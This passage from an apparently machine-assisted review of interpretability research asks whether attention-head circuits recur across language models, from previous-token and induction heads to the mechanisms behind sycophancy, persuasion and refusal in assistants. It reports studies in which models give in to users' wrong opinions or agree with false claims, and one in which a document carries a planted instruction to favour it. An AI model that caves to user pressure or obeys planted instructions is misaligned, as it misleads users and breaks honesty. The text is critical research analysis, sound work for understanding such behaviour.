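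The diffusion training changed the objective, the data and the way the model generates text at once, so it is unclear which change caused the shift. Countdown is the most likely example of a newly built mechanism in these studies. Dream solves 47.7% of the problems and Qwen, its parent model, solves 23.6%, and their important connections hardly overlap. Removing Dream's early-layer structures also hurt its Countdown accuracy more than removing random or late-layer ones did, so Dream does use them. But training may have adapted early-layer components that Qwen uses for other tasks. Inserting Dream's early-layer activations into Qwen could not settle this by itself, because Qwen's later layers were never trained to use them. Researchers would also need to find out what those components do in Qwen before the diffusion training.

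## What counts as the same mechanism in two models, and how far basic circuits recur

The two Gupta studies could match heads by their number before and after training because the models in each comparison came from one set of weights. Heads in Llama and OLMo can't be matched this way because their developers pretrained them separately. To claim that a mechanism recurs in both, a researcher first has to decide what counts as the same mechanism, and there are at least five options.

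| Sense | What the two models share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| position | the components are in the same place, such as layer 3 or halfway up the network | locate them in each model |
| functional role | some component does the same job, wherever it is | run the same causal tests in each model |
| algorithm | the same steps happen in the same order | patch the connections between components |
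| representation up to a learned map | a fitted function converts one model's internal states into the other's | fit the function on some texts and test it on others |
| development | the mechanism appears at the same point in training | test a series of checkpoints |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes a similar list of five "axes of correspondence". Three are function, position and development. The fourth, *relational* correspondence, means that components interact with other components in similar ways. It is the closest to sharing an algorithm, because an algorithm partly depends on which component feeds which. The fifth, *configurational* correspondence, means that a function occupies a particular region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

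Two models can match in one sense and differ in another. Suppose each has a head that attends to the previous token, in layer 3 of one model and layer 6 of the other, and that both heads appear after 2 billion tokens of training. In the first model, a later head uses that head's output to continue repeated phrases, while in the second, a later head uses it to assemble words that span several tokens. The previous-token heads match in role and development but not in position, and the models may handle repeated phrases by different algorithms.

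### When head numbers mean something

Within a layer, the network adds up the outputs of all the heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. Which head number ends up performing a given function therefore depends arbitrarily on the random starting weights. Layer numbers are more informative, because a head can only use the outputs of earlier layers.

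Two models derived from the same base model inherit its arbitrary head numbering, so it makes sense to ask whether head 7 still does the same job in both.

A shared origin makes head numbers comparable, but heads may not keep their roles even within one training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed individual heads through the pretraining of Pythia-160M. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still work out who gets the drink.

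### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott's own case study looks at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He chose them because they are simple and useful for predicting text, so they should recur if anything does. The models were Pythia at four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. He ran each one at 16 checkpoints on sentences from ten English stories and gave every head $h$ the score

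$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 0.8 means that on average 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

At all four model sizes, the highest score in each model began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in these highest scores. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

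Position was much less regular. In the 14M models, the strongest previous-token head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, the scores tended only weakly to peak in the middle layers.

The developmental result is somewhat less precise than it sounds. Trott tested only a few checkpoints after step 1,000, so he could not have detected small differences in timing beyond that point. He also reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the score curves of two models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The study measured where heads attend and did not intervene on them, so it shows that the heads share an attention pattern but not that they play the same role in predicting text.

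Trott discusses several objections to his project. One is that interpretability might only need to describe individual models. He replies that researchers have generally hoped for findings that apply widely, and that without them the field would have to study a few important models and start again whenever those changed. Another is that automated tools could soon find the circuits in every new model, leaving nothing to generalise. Trott thinks researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to make sense of the circuits. This is a good reason for a scientist to want such a theory, but a developer who only needs to check one model could do without it.

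Trott considers a shared function the only strictly necessary condition for calling two circuits the same, though other kinds of correspondence add confidence and help to explain differences. Previous-token heads may seem too easy a case, but he wanted a lower bound, because a theory of generalisation should work here if it works anywhere. That is reasonable, but his positive result is little evidence about something as complicated as caving. He concedes that few developers release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones.

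### Induction heads and the hope for universal circuits

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks, an idea now known as the *universality hypothesis*. The best-known example in language models is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) described. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later contains "Anna" again:

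1. At "Kowalski", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", an induction head looks for a token with that record and finds "Kowalski".
3. The induction head copies "Kowalski" to the output as the likely next word.

Induction heads match across models in several senses. According to Trott's summary of the literature, they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. By definition, they also have the same relation to previous-token heads. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying a word in five Pythia models also follow this two-step mechanism. In the 70M model, the mechanism was much more reproducible than the rest of the circuit. All three searches found 82% of the connections common to every condition, compared with 1% of those specific to one condition.

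Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied universality in small networks whose solutions they could work out in full. The networks learned group operations, such as addition on a clock face. They drew on a common family of solutions, but different networks learned different members of that family. This is evidence for *weak* universality, in which networks share a general kind of solution, and against *strong* universality, in which they also share the details. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, still describe the choice between the two as unresolved.

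### Following circuits through 300 billion tokens

Tigges and colleagues extended the question to ordinary language models and to all of pretraining. They used attribution patching to search for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints spanning 300 billion training tokens. The four tasks were indirect object identification, completing a range of years, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

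The parts appeared in a consistent order. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-copying heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same, starting by working out the name-task circuit in Pythia-160M at the end of training. It has the same three basic steps as the circuit in GPT-2 small, and the last step favours the name that is not repeated. They then used path patching to measure how much of the effect at each step passed through heads with the expected role. For the last step, this share was above 70% at every checkpoint they tested once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the other steps, it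 was generally above 50%. The shares did not change suddenly when individual heads lost their roles.

The circuits still differed in some respects. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no *duplicate-token heads*, which attend directly from a word to its earlier occurrence, but the larger models' circuits do have them. In Pythia, heads that lower the score of a repeated name help with the task, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small work against the correct answer. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components.

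These results are evidence that Pythia models of different sizes share an algorithm, but all the models had the same architecture and training data, and the team tracked the algorithm during training for only one task. The team also warns that harder tasks may have more varied solutions.

### The same recipe with new random seeds

Bali and colleagues asked whether models with the same architecture and training data end up with the same attention heads. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 designs, using 50 random seeds for each design with two to eight layers and five for each design with 12 layers. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention patterns, across 100 prompts, in the same layer of another model. They could compare the patterns directly because every head's pattern consists of weights on the same tokens.

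Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Switching the optimiser to AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper models, with almost no effect on how well those models predicted text. The choice of optimiser, which a developer may barely think about, can therefore change how similar the heads are even when the architecture and data stay the same.

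Part of the dip in the middle may come from the matching method. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do. If all the heads in a layer look alike, a close match for each is easy to find in another model, even if training has not reproduced any particular head.

They also report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different similarity measure for the stream. The result is still plausible because different sets of contributions can add up to the same total.

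*Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar split between levels in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Grouping tasks by circuit similarity produced nearly the same groups in both models, such as number comparison, subject–verb agreement and factual recall. But nine heads that the study considered as possible shared components had no significant effect on any task in Pythia, and random heads did as well or better on the gender tasks.

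### One task, three implementations?

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the most direct case against shared circuits, comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers has 64 feed-forward blocks, but a token passes through only 8 of them, so the model uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

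For each task, Xu picked heads with a certain attention pattern, such as attending to the previous token, and removed them by replacing their outputs with an average over the prompts. When a pattern seemed to matter, Xu usually repeated the test on ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, as a control. The table lists the kind of head Xu considered most important in each of the 12 combinations, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing those heads.

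| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drink? | previous token (−82) | repeated name (−32) | correct name (−18) |
| Complete a later year | starting year (−69) | starting year (−1) | previous token (−6) |
| Next item in a series | current item (−38) | current item (−81) | previous token (−58) |
| Who lives in which city? | the right city, after filtering (−16) | previous token (−32) | previous token (−38) |

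On the drink task, all three models preferred the correct name in at least 99.6% of prompts, but they depended on different heads. Removing previous-token heads ruined Pythia's performance and slightly improved OLMo's. Removing the same heads had no effect on Pythia's accuracy at completing years, so the removal had not just damaged the model in general. Xu concludes that models can implement the same capability in different ways, and that researchers need to search for the circuit again in every model.

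The practical advice is sound, but the evidence for different algorithms is weaker. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task in GPT-2 small contains previous-token heads, heads that respond to the repeated name and heads that copy the correct one, so all of these kinds of head can be parts of one procedure. Because GPT-2 small has backup heads, Xu's test would have made the usual copying heads look unimportant in the same model where Wang and colleagues discovered them. Two models could therefore follow the same steps but have backups at different steps.

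A second result from Pythia fits this explanation. Removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. When Xu removed both groups, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Xu's second group may include the heads that Tigges and colleagues found to lower a repeated name's score in Pythia, because both attend to that name from the end of the sentence. If so, the two studies' findings on Pythia may be closer than their conclusions suggest.

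Xu's summary, that no two of the 12 combinations have the same most important kind of head with a comparable effect, also depends heavily on the size of the effect. On the city task, previous-token heads were the most important kind in both OLMo and OLMoE, with similar effects. On the year task, the same kind of head was most important in Pythia and OLMo, although removing it from OLMo reduced only the margin in favour of valid years and barely changed the accuracy. The result for OLMo on series is particularly uncertain because all five heads are in the first layer, where removing even five random heads caused an average drop of 58 points.

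Each model comes from a single training run, so a difference between Pythia and OLMo could come from the random seed alone. Xu's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models tend to build on previous-token heads has the same problem, because it is based on three tasks in one such model. GPT-2 small also preferred the correct name in only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way, so comparisons with earlier work on this task need caution.

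### Checking a claim about arithmetic circuits

A much more optimistic figure comes from Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They report that circuits for modular arithmetic, in this case adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, have 52% to 82% structural similarity across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The points in these circuits are transcoder features, and the similarity between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

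*What, Where, and How* (Uddin et al., 2026), a study of code models, points out that features in one model have no built-in correspondence to features in another. Uddin and colleagues therefore matched features whose activations correlate, and counted a connection as shared if it joined matched features. The result depends on how strict the matching is, and they give no figure for the overlap expected by chance.

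The reported similarities are also inconsistent with the circuit sizes. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 connections in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if every connection in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one, the similarity would be 3,412/8,923, or 0.38, but the paper reports 0.82. For factual questions, the highest possible value is 0.53 and the reported one is 0.74. Matching several features in one model to a single feature in the other could change the counts, but Uddin and colleagues do not describe doing this. The reported range is also inconsistent with their detailed results for arithmetic, which run from 0.68 to 0.82.

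Such high values would be surprising in any case, because *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found a typical overlap of about 0.5 between circuits for variants of one task within the same model. Uddin and colleagues' method also leaves out attention heads, although arithmetic requires a model to combine information from different tokens. Their study therefore provides no reliable evidence that arithmetic circuits recur.

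### Do models come to represent the world alike?

The information that components produce may be easier to match across models than the components themselves. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data. As evidence, they measured models' internal states and found that these were more similar among more capable models.

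Each model has its own coordinates, so researchers compare relations between inputs rather than the individual numbers in these states. For a text about violins, a *local* measure might list the ten texts with the closest states in each of two models and count how many appear in both lists. A *global* measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities across all the texts.

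Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. They used random permutations to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, and corrected for it. After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

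The correction is open to dispute. Studies often report the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of another, and this maximum tends to rise with the number of layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting this maximum can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is currently better than the evidence for one common geometry.

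### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Another way to compare representations is to take a direction that has a known effect in one model, convert it with a learned map and test whether it has the same effect in the other. Several experiments have done this with *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its output. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used such maps to steer large models with vectors from small ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, where in most cases their effects followed similar trends to those in the original models.

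How well a vector transfers between models can depend on the concept it represents. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that make the 2B version of Gemma 2 answer in a particular language and tested them in the 9B version. Some worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors, while others hardly worked at all.

Those pairs came from one family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all of them post-trained. They fitted a map from model A to model B on 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts of interest:

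$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' internal states for the same text. A steering vector $\delta_A$ from model A is a change in the state, so the constant $b$ cancels and model B receives $M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$.

A probe needs a different conversion because it turns a state into a score. Model A's probe computes $w_A \cdot h_A$. To apply it to model B, we first estimate $h_A$ from $h_B$ with a map in the other direction, $M_{B \to A}$. Apart from a constant, the score is then $w_A \cdot M_{B\to A} h_B$, which equals the score from applying the probe $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$ directly to model B.

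The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, each tested on six ordered pairs of models, for 12 cases in total. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors when both had the same side effect on neutral text. Probes transferred better than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, but nine cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, so they describe the difference only as a tendency. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts.

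To check that the learned correspondence is responsible for the effect, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares its transferred vectors with random directions and with vectors from a map fitted to shuffled concept pairs. If a shuffled map steered the model equally well, the match between concepts could not explain the result.

### Why a working map does not show matching circuits

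A map between two models relates their internal states at chosen layers, but it doesn't show how each model computed those states. Suppose one model stores "the user suggested B" along some direction because a single head copied the letter from the user's remark. In a second model, an early head copies the letter to an intermediate token, and another head copies it from there. If the final states carry the same information, a map could convert one into the other perfectly, even though the circuits differ. Disabling the head that copies the letter directly to the final position would remove the signal in the first model, but the second model has no such head.

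Steering also doesn't show how the state arose, because the experimenter inserts the vector directly. If the output changes as expected, some later components in the network respond to that direction, but they may be different components in each model. Sadeghi and Becker claim only that their experiment tests what a direction does in the target model, and not that it establishes that the two representations are identical.

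A map can also fail even when the circuits are similar. The fitted map is linear, so it may miss a more complicated relation between the two sets of states, and it may work poorly for a concept that was rare in the texts used to fit it. When directions for political sensitivity fail to transfer between models, for example, the models may still use similar mechanisms to respond to political questions. To compare the mechanisms, researchers have to find the components in each model and intervene on them.

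## Whether assistant mechanisms recur across model families

In 2026, several teams looked for shared mechanisms across model families behind two assistant policies, sycophancy (giving in to a user) and refusing a request. They mostly found shared functional roles. A few attention heads do a similar job in each model, but their head numbers differ and they are often in different layers. There is less evidence for a shared algorithm, and most of it concerns sycophancy.

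### How few heads carry a cue

Gupta and colleagues searched for the attention heads responsible for caving in four assistants from three families. They patched one head at a time and ranked the heads by how many switched answers each reversed. They then patched the top-ranked heads together on a different set of switched answers. The table shows how many of those answers returned to the correct option, pooled over four kinds of cue.

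| Model | Best 8 heads | Best 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44% | 58% |

In the three smaller models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure looks slightly better than it should, because 20% of its test answers were also used to select the heads.

At least some of the heads act on more than one kind of cue. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads still reversed 81% to 98% of the switched answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2 9B. The researchers did not run this test on the Qwen models.

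These results support the view that a functional role recurs, but they provide little evidence about where the heads that perform it sit. The main heads that write the cue's effect to the output are in layers 15 and 17 of Llama's 32, and in layers 24 and 26 of Qwen-2.5 7B's 28. The initial search covered only a band of middle layers, about 40% of each model's depth. Gupta and colleagues found the Qwen heads in an extra scan of later layers, which they added after seeing the first ranking. The finding that the heads are in "middle and late layers" therefore partly reflects which layers were searched.

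The mechanism is probably more spread out in Qwen-2.5 14B than in the 7B version, but it is hard to say by how much. Eight heads are a smaller share of the 14B model, which has 1,920 heads to the 7B model's 784. This doesn't fully explain the 14B model's lower figures, because 16 of its heads (0.8%) still reversed only 58% of the switched answers, while eight heads in the 7B model (1.0%) reversed 85%. However, Gupta and colleagues selected the 14B heads on two kinds of cue and tested them on all four, which made the test harder than it was for the other models.

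### Does the opinion arrive before the answer?

A head that reverses caving could be carrying the user's opinion, or it could just be carrying the answer that the model has settled on. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated these possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used science questions that the model answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion, and gave each question in three forms:

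- a plain prompt, on which the model answers D
- a prompt with the user's opinion, on which it answers B
- a prompt with no opinion but with the labels B and D swapped, on which it also answers B, this time correctly

They then replaced the internal state at the last token with the state from the plain prompt, one layer at a time. On the label-swapped prompt, this had almost no effect up to layer 16 of Llama, but from layer 17 it suddenly restored the answer D, so the model must look up its answer at about that depth. On the prompt with the opinion, the replacement began to work around layer 12, so some information about the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the answer did.

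Chen and colleagues report the same order in all three models, which is evidence for a shared algorithm as well as a shared role, but the depth varies. The last layer before the answer appears is layer 16 in Llama and 17 in Mistral, about halfway through each network, and layer 27 in Gemma, about two thirds of the way through.

The number of heads involved varies too. In Llama, patching the four most important early heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

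Further tests in Llama make it unlikely that these *opinion heads* simply copy a letter. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for "hydrogen".

Chen and colleagues also moved the output of individual heads from one question to an unrelated one. Output from heads that retrieve the answer transferred the first question's wrong answer. Output from the opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that it mostly works as a pointer to something in the prompt it came from. Later heads would then use the pointer to find the answer.

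A user can also apply pressure without naming an answer, by asking "Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same for this pushback as for a stated opinion. Several of the others carried information about the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. There is no result for Gemma-2-9B, because it gave in to pushback on so few questions that only 12 were usable.

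Gupta and colleagues' two-turn experiments are consistent with this. When a user challenged a correct answer and the model retracted it, patching the cue-following heads reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2 2B but only 44% in Llama. Anyone claiming that sycophancy has the same mechanism in two families therefore has to specify the kind of pressure. Even a single model seems to use partly different heads for different kinds of pressure.

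### The same head in separate studies

A bare opinion gives a model little reason to change its answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead used passages that argued for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, authority or emotion. The study tested Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 on four-option questions. It used activation patching to replace each component's output with its output from a neutral prompt, and measured how far this restored the probability of the correct answer.

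In every model, one or a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect, and the feed-forward blocks for much less. The same was true when the models picked the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to favour it.

Using Llama as their main example, Sun and colleagues propose this sequence:

1. Early heads attend to persuasive keywords and change a feature in the internal states at the answer options.
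2. That feature determines which option a few later "decision heads" attend to.
3. The decision heads copy that option towards the output.

They report the same mechanism in all four families. The claim covers the order of the steps and the connections between them, so if it is right, the models share an algorithm.

The decision heads seem to switch between discrete options rather than combine the evidence for each. In Llama, the internal states just after the main decision head fall into four clusters, one per option. Successful persuasion moves them from the cluster for the correct option to the one for the wrong option, with few states in between.

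The studies agree most closely on individual heads. In the same OLMo-2 7B checkpoint, Sun and colleagues identified head 19 in layer 18 as the main decision head, and Gupta and colleagues separately found it to be the most important head for cues. In Llama, both teams identified head 24 in layer 17 and two heads in layer 15, although one team used Llama 3 and the other Llama 3.1. This many matches would be very unlikely if Meta had pretrained the two Llama models from separate random weights, so inheritance is the natural explanation.

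These matches show that different prompts and methods can identify the same head within one lineage. They make the findings for Llama and OLMo more credible, but they do not show that mechanisms recur across families.

It is also unclear how the accounts fit together at layer 15. Chen and colleagues place this layer before the model looks up its answer, so a head there could carry an opinion but should not yet retrieve an answer. Sun and colleagues include two layer-15 heads among those that copy the chosen option. Both could be right if these two heads copy the option in a form that later layers still have to convert. Moving the heads' outputs between unrelated questions, as Chen and colleagues did with the heads they studied, would help settle this.

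### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the broadest claim about sycophancy, covering twelve open models from five laboratories, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It tests whether a model that agrees with a false claim has failed to detect the error or has detected it and agreed anyway. The paper compares the attention heads that respond when a user states a wrong opinion with those that respond when the model evaluates a false statement on its own.

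For each head $h$, Pandey takes the difference between its average outputs in the two conditions of a task, such as wrong and correct opinions, and measures its size:

$$w_h = \left\| W_O^{h}\,(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-}) \right\|$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average outputs before the matrix $W_O^h$ maps them into the residual stream. He then lists the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task. Two random lists of this length would share about one head. The real lists shared between 40% of their heads (16 of 40 in Phi-4) and 87% (13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B).

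Across the twelve models, heads sensitive to a user's false opinion also tend to be sensitive to false statements in general. Pandey compared the two tasks within each model and did not match heads in Gemma to heads in Phi. In more detailed tests, he measured the causal effects of connections between heads within Gemma-2-2B and within Phi-4. In each model, the effects for different tasks correlated at 0.97 or higher, which supports the overlap in those two families.

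The role of these heads is less clear. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%. When Chen and colleagues disabled opinion heads, their models instead became less sycophantic. The heads in Pandey's experiment therefore seem to reduce Gemma's agreement with false claims. This fits his view that the model registers the error, but not his conclusion that the same heads drive agreement.

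Chen and colleagues suggest as an explanation that Pandey's heads probably respond to whether a claim is true, since he found them by contrasting wrong opinions with correct ones. That comparison would miss a head that responds equally to any opinion, because its responses would cancel out.

Pandey also silenced the shared heads in Qwen3-8B, and the model's accuracy on factual statements was 50% both before and after. Guessing on a balanced true-or-false test would also give 50% on average, so the unchanged score cannot show that the model's factual judgement survived.

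Studies have thus proposed at least three roles: carrying an opinion, selecting an answer, and responding to falsehood. Each role recurs in several model families, according to the study that proposed it. The three may be parts of one larger mechanism, but nobody has yet traced them all in the same model with the same prompts.

### A trigger and later amplifiers

The most detailed comparison of refusal is in Frank's *How Alignment Routes*, which covers Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The earlier account of Qwen3-8B described a head in layer 17 with small effects on an internal measure of refusal, and later heads that contributed less when Frank disabled it. He calls the layer-17 head a *gate* and the later heads *amplifiers*. He looked for the same arrangement in the other two models, using 120 pairs of sensitive prompts and matched controls for each model.

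| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 36 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 of 32 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Necessity and sufficiency are percentages of the gap between sensitive and control prompts. The last column counts heads whose direct contribution to refusal fell by more than sampling error would explain.

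The mechanisms match across models in functional role and, to some extent, in the order of their steps. The gates are in different layers, but all are between about 40% and 55% of the way through the network. This similarity in depth may partly be because Frank tested only a small set of candidates in each model.

The evidence for an order is reasonable but incomplete. Disabling the gate weakened 10 of the 14 later heads, so some of the proposed amplifiers may not depend on it. The statistical test also shows only whether a head's contribution changed, not whether disabling the gate had a larger effect than disabling another head in the same layer. In Gemma, the internal effects barely changed the model's behaviour. Even a wider intervention reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 prompts to 29.

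Frank also screened nine models from six laboratories, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, he measured the necessity and sufficiency of a fixed set of candidate heads and picked the head with the highest sum of the two. The necessity of the selected heads ranged from 1.0% of the gap in Mistral-7B to 4.7% in GLM-Z1-9B.

These screens do not establish a shared mechanism, as Frank says. A ranking always puts some head first, even in a network with no gate. The selected heads also had more necessity than sufficiency, and Frank's definitions treat a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier. Most importantly, he did not disable the selected heads to see whether later heads depended on them. The screens identify heads to investigate in these nine models, but the evidence for a trigger followed by amplifiers comes from three models.

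### Political and safety directions

Frank's earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compares directions instead of heads. In each of five models, Frank computed the political direction described earlier, then used the same method to compute a *safety direction* from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The two directions might be similar if a model treats political questions as a kind of harmful request.

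He compared them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the models from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Microsoft (Phi), the cosine was at most about 0.06 in the middle layers. Yi, from 01.AI, gave similar results. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 in layers 4 to 6, then fell to 0.51 in layers 15 to 18 and to about zero in the late layers.

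The GLM result depends on the prompts, so the apparent difference between laboratories may not hold more generally. When Frank recomputed the political direction from a broader set of questions, the cosine in layer 6 dropped from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30. GLM may treat a few narrow topics much like harmful requests without treating politics in general that way.

The near-zero cosines in the other models do not show that they share a mechanism either. Two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in magnitude. The two directions are unrelated in each of these models, but the models could still use either direction differently.

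Sample size also affects the result. Frank had estimated a cosine of 0.83 for Yi from eight pairs of safety prompts, but it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

Frank also tested whether a political direction from Qwen3-8B works in GLM-4-9B. GLM refused five of 48 prompts before he applied the direction and four after, so it had no clear effect. The cosine between the Qwen direction and GLM's own political direction was 0.004.

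The failed transfer is weak evidence that political routing is specific to each laboratory. Frank transferred the direction without a learned map, so the transfer would probably have failed even if the models represented politics in the same way. The test also started with only five refusals, so it could not have detected a modest effect. It covered only one pair of models, because DeepSeek's and Phi's internal states have a different number of dimensions from Qwen's, and Qwen's vector cannot be applied to them directly.

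### Character traits

The same problems arise for *persona vectors*, directions that correspond to a character trait such as sycophancy or cruelty. Researchers usually compute them in the same way, by taking the average difference between a model's internal states when it shows the trait and when it does not. If vectors for a trait were useful in both Llama and Qwen, they would share a functional role, but researchers would still need a learned map to show that the two models represent the trait similarly.

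A direction's name can also be misleading. Pandey computed what he calls a sycophancy direction in each model by comparing prompts in which the user's opinion is wrong with prompts in which it is correct. Removing the direction raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The direction seems to represent something about the falsehood of the user's claim rather than a disposition to agree, because removing such a disposition should have lowered the rate. Its removal has a similar effect in both families.

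*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and looks for the sentence in which a model commits to a user's incorrect suggestion. Classifiers detected these sentences from internal activations with 74% to 85% accuracy in four models based on Llama, Qwen and Falcon. All four models therefore contain information about the commitment, but probing alone does not show that they share a circuit.

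Pandey's experiments are another reason to study heads and directions separately. In five models, some heads that respond to false claims also respond when a user states an opinion on a contested question with no correct answer. But the directions for the two cases are almost at right angles in each model. Two assistants could therefore use heads with similar roles for a trait and still represent it differently.

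### Why a mechanism might recur

Some recurrence follows from the architecture. Only attention moves information between tokens, so in any model that gives in to the user's opinion, at least one attention head must help carry that opinion. It is more informative that so few heads have such large effects, and that the opinion arrives before the answer in three separately pretrained models.

The multiple-choice format may also explain some of the similarity between families. It requires every model to compare the options, choose one and produce its letter. Any model that does this well might develop heads for selecting an option, and a hint could affect those heads in much the same way across models. Chen and colleagues' result on questions without letters suggests the opinion heads have a wider use, at least in Llama. But in Gupta and colleagues' tests on open-ended trivia, patching the heads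 reversed far fewer answers, so some of the apparent similarity may be specific to multiple choice.

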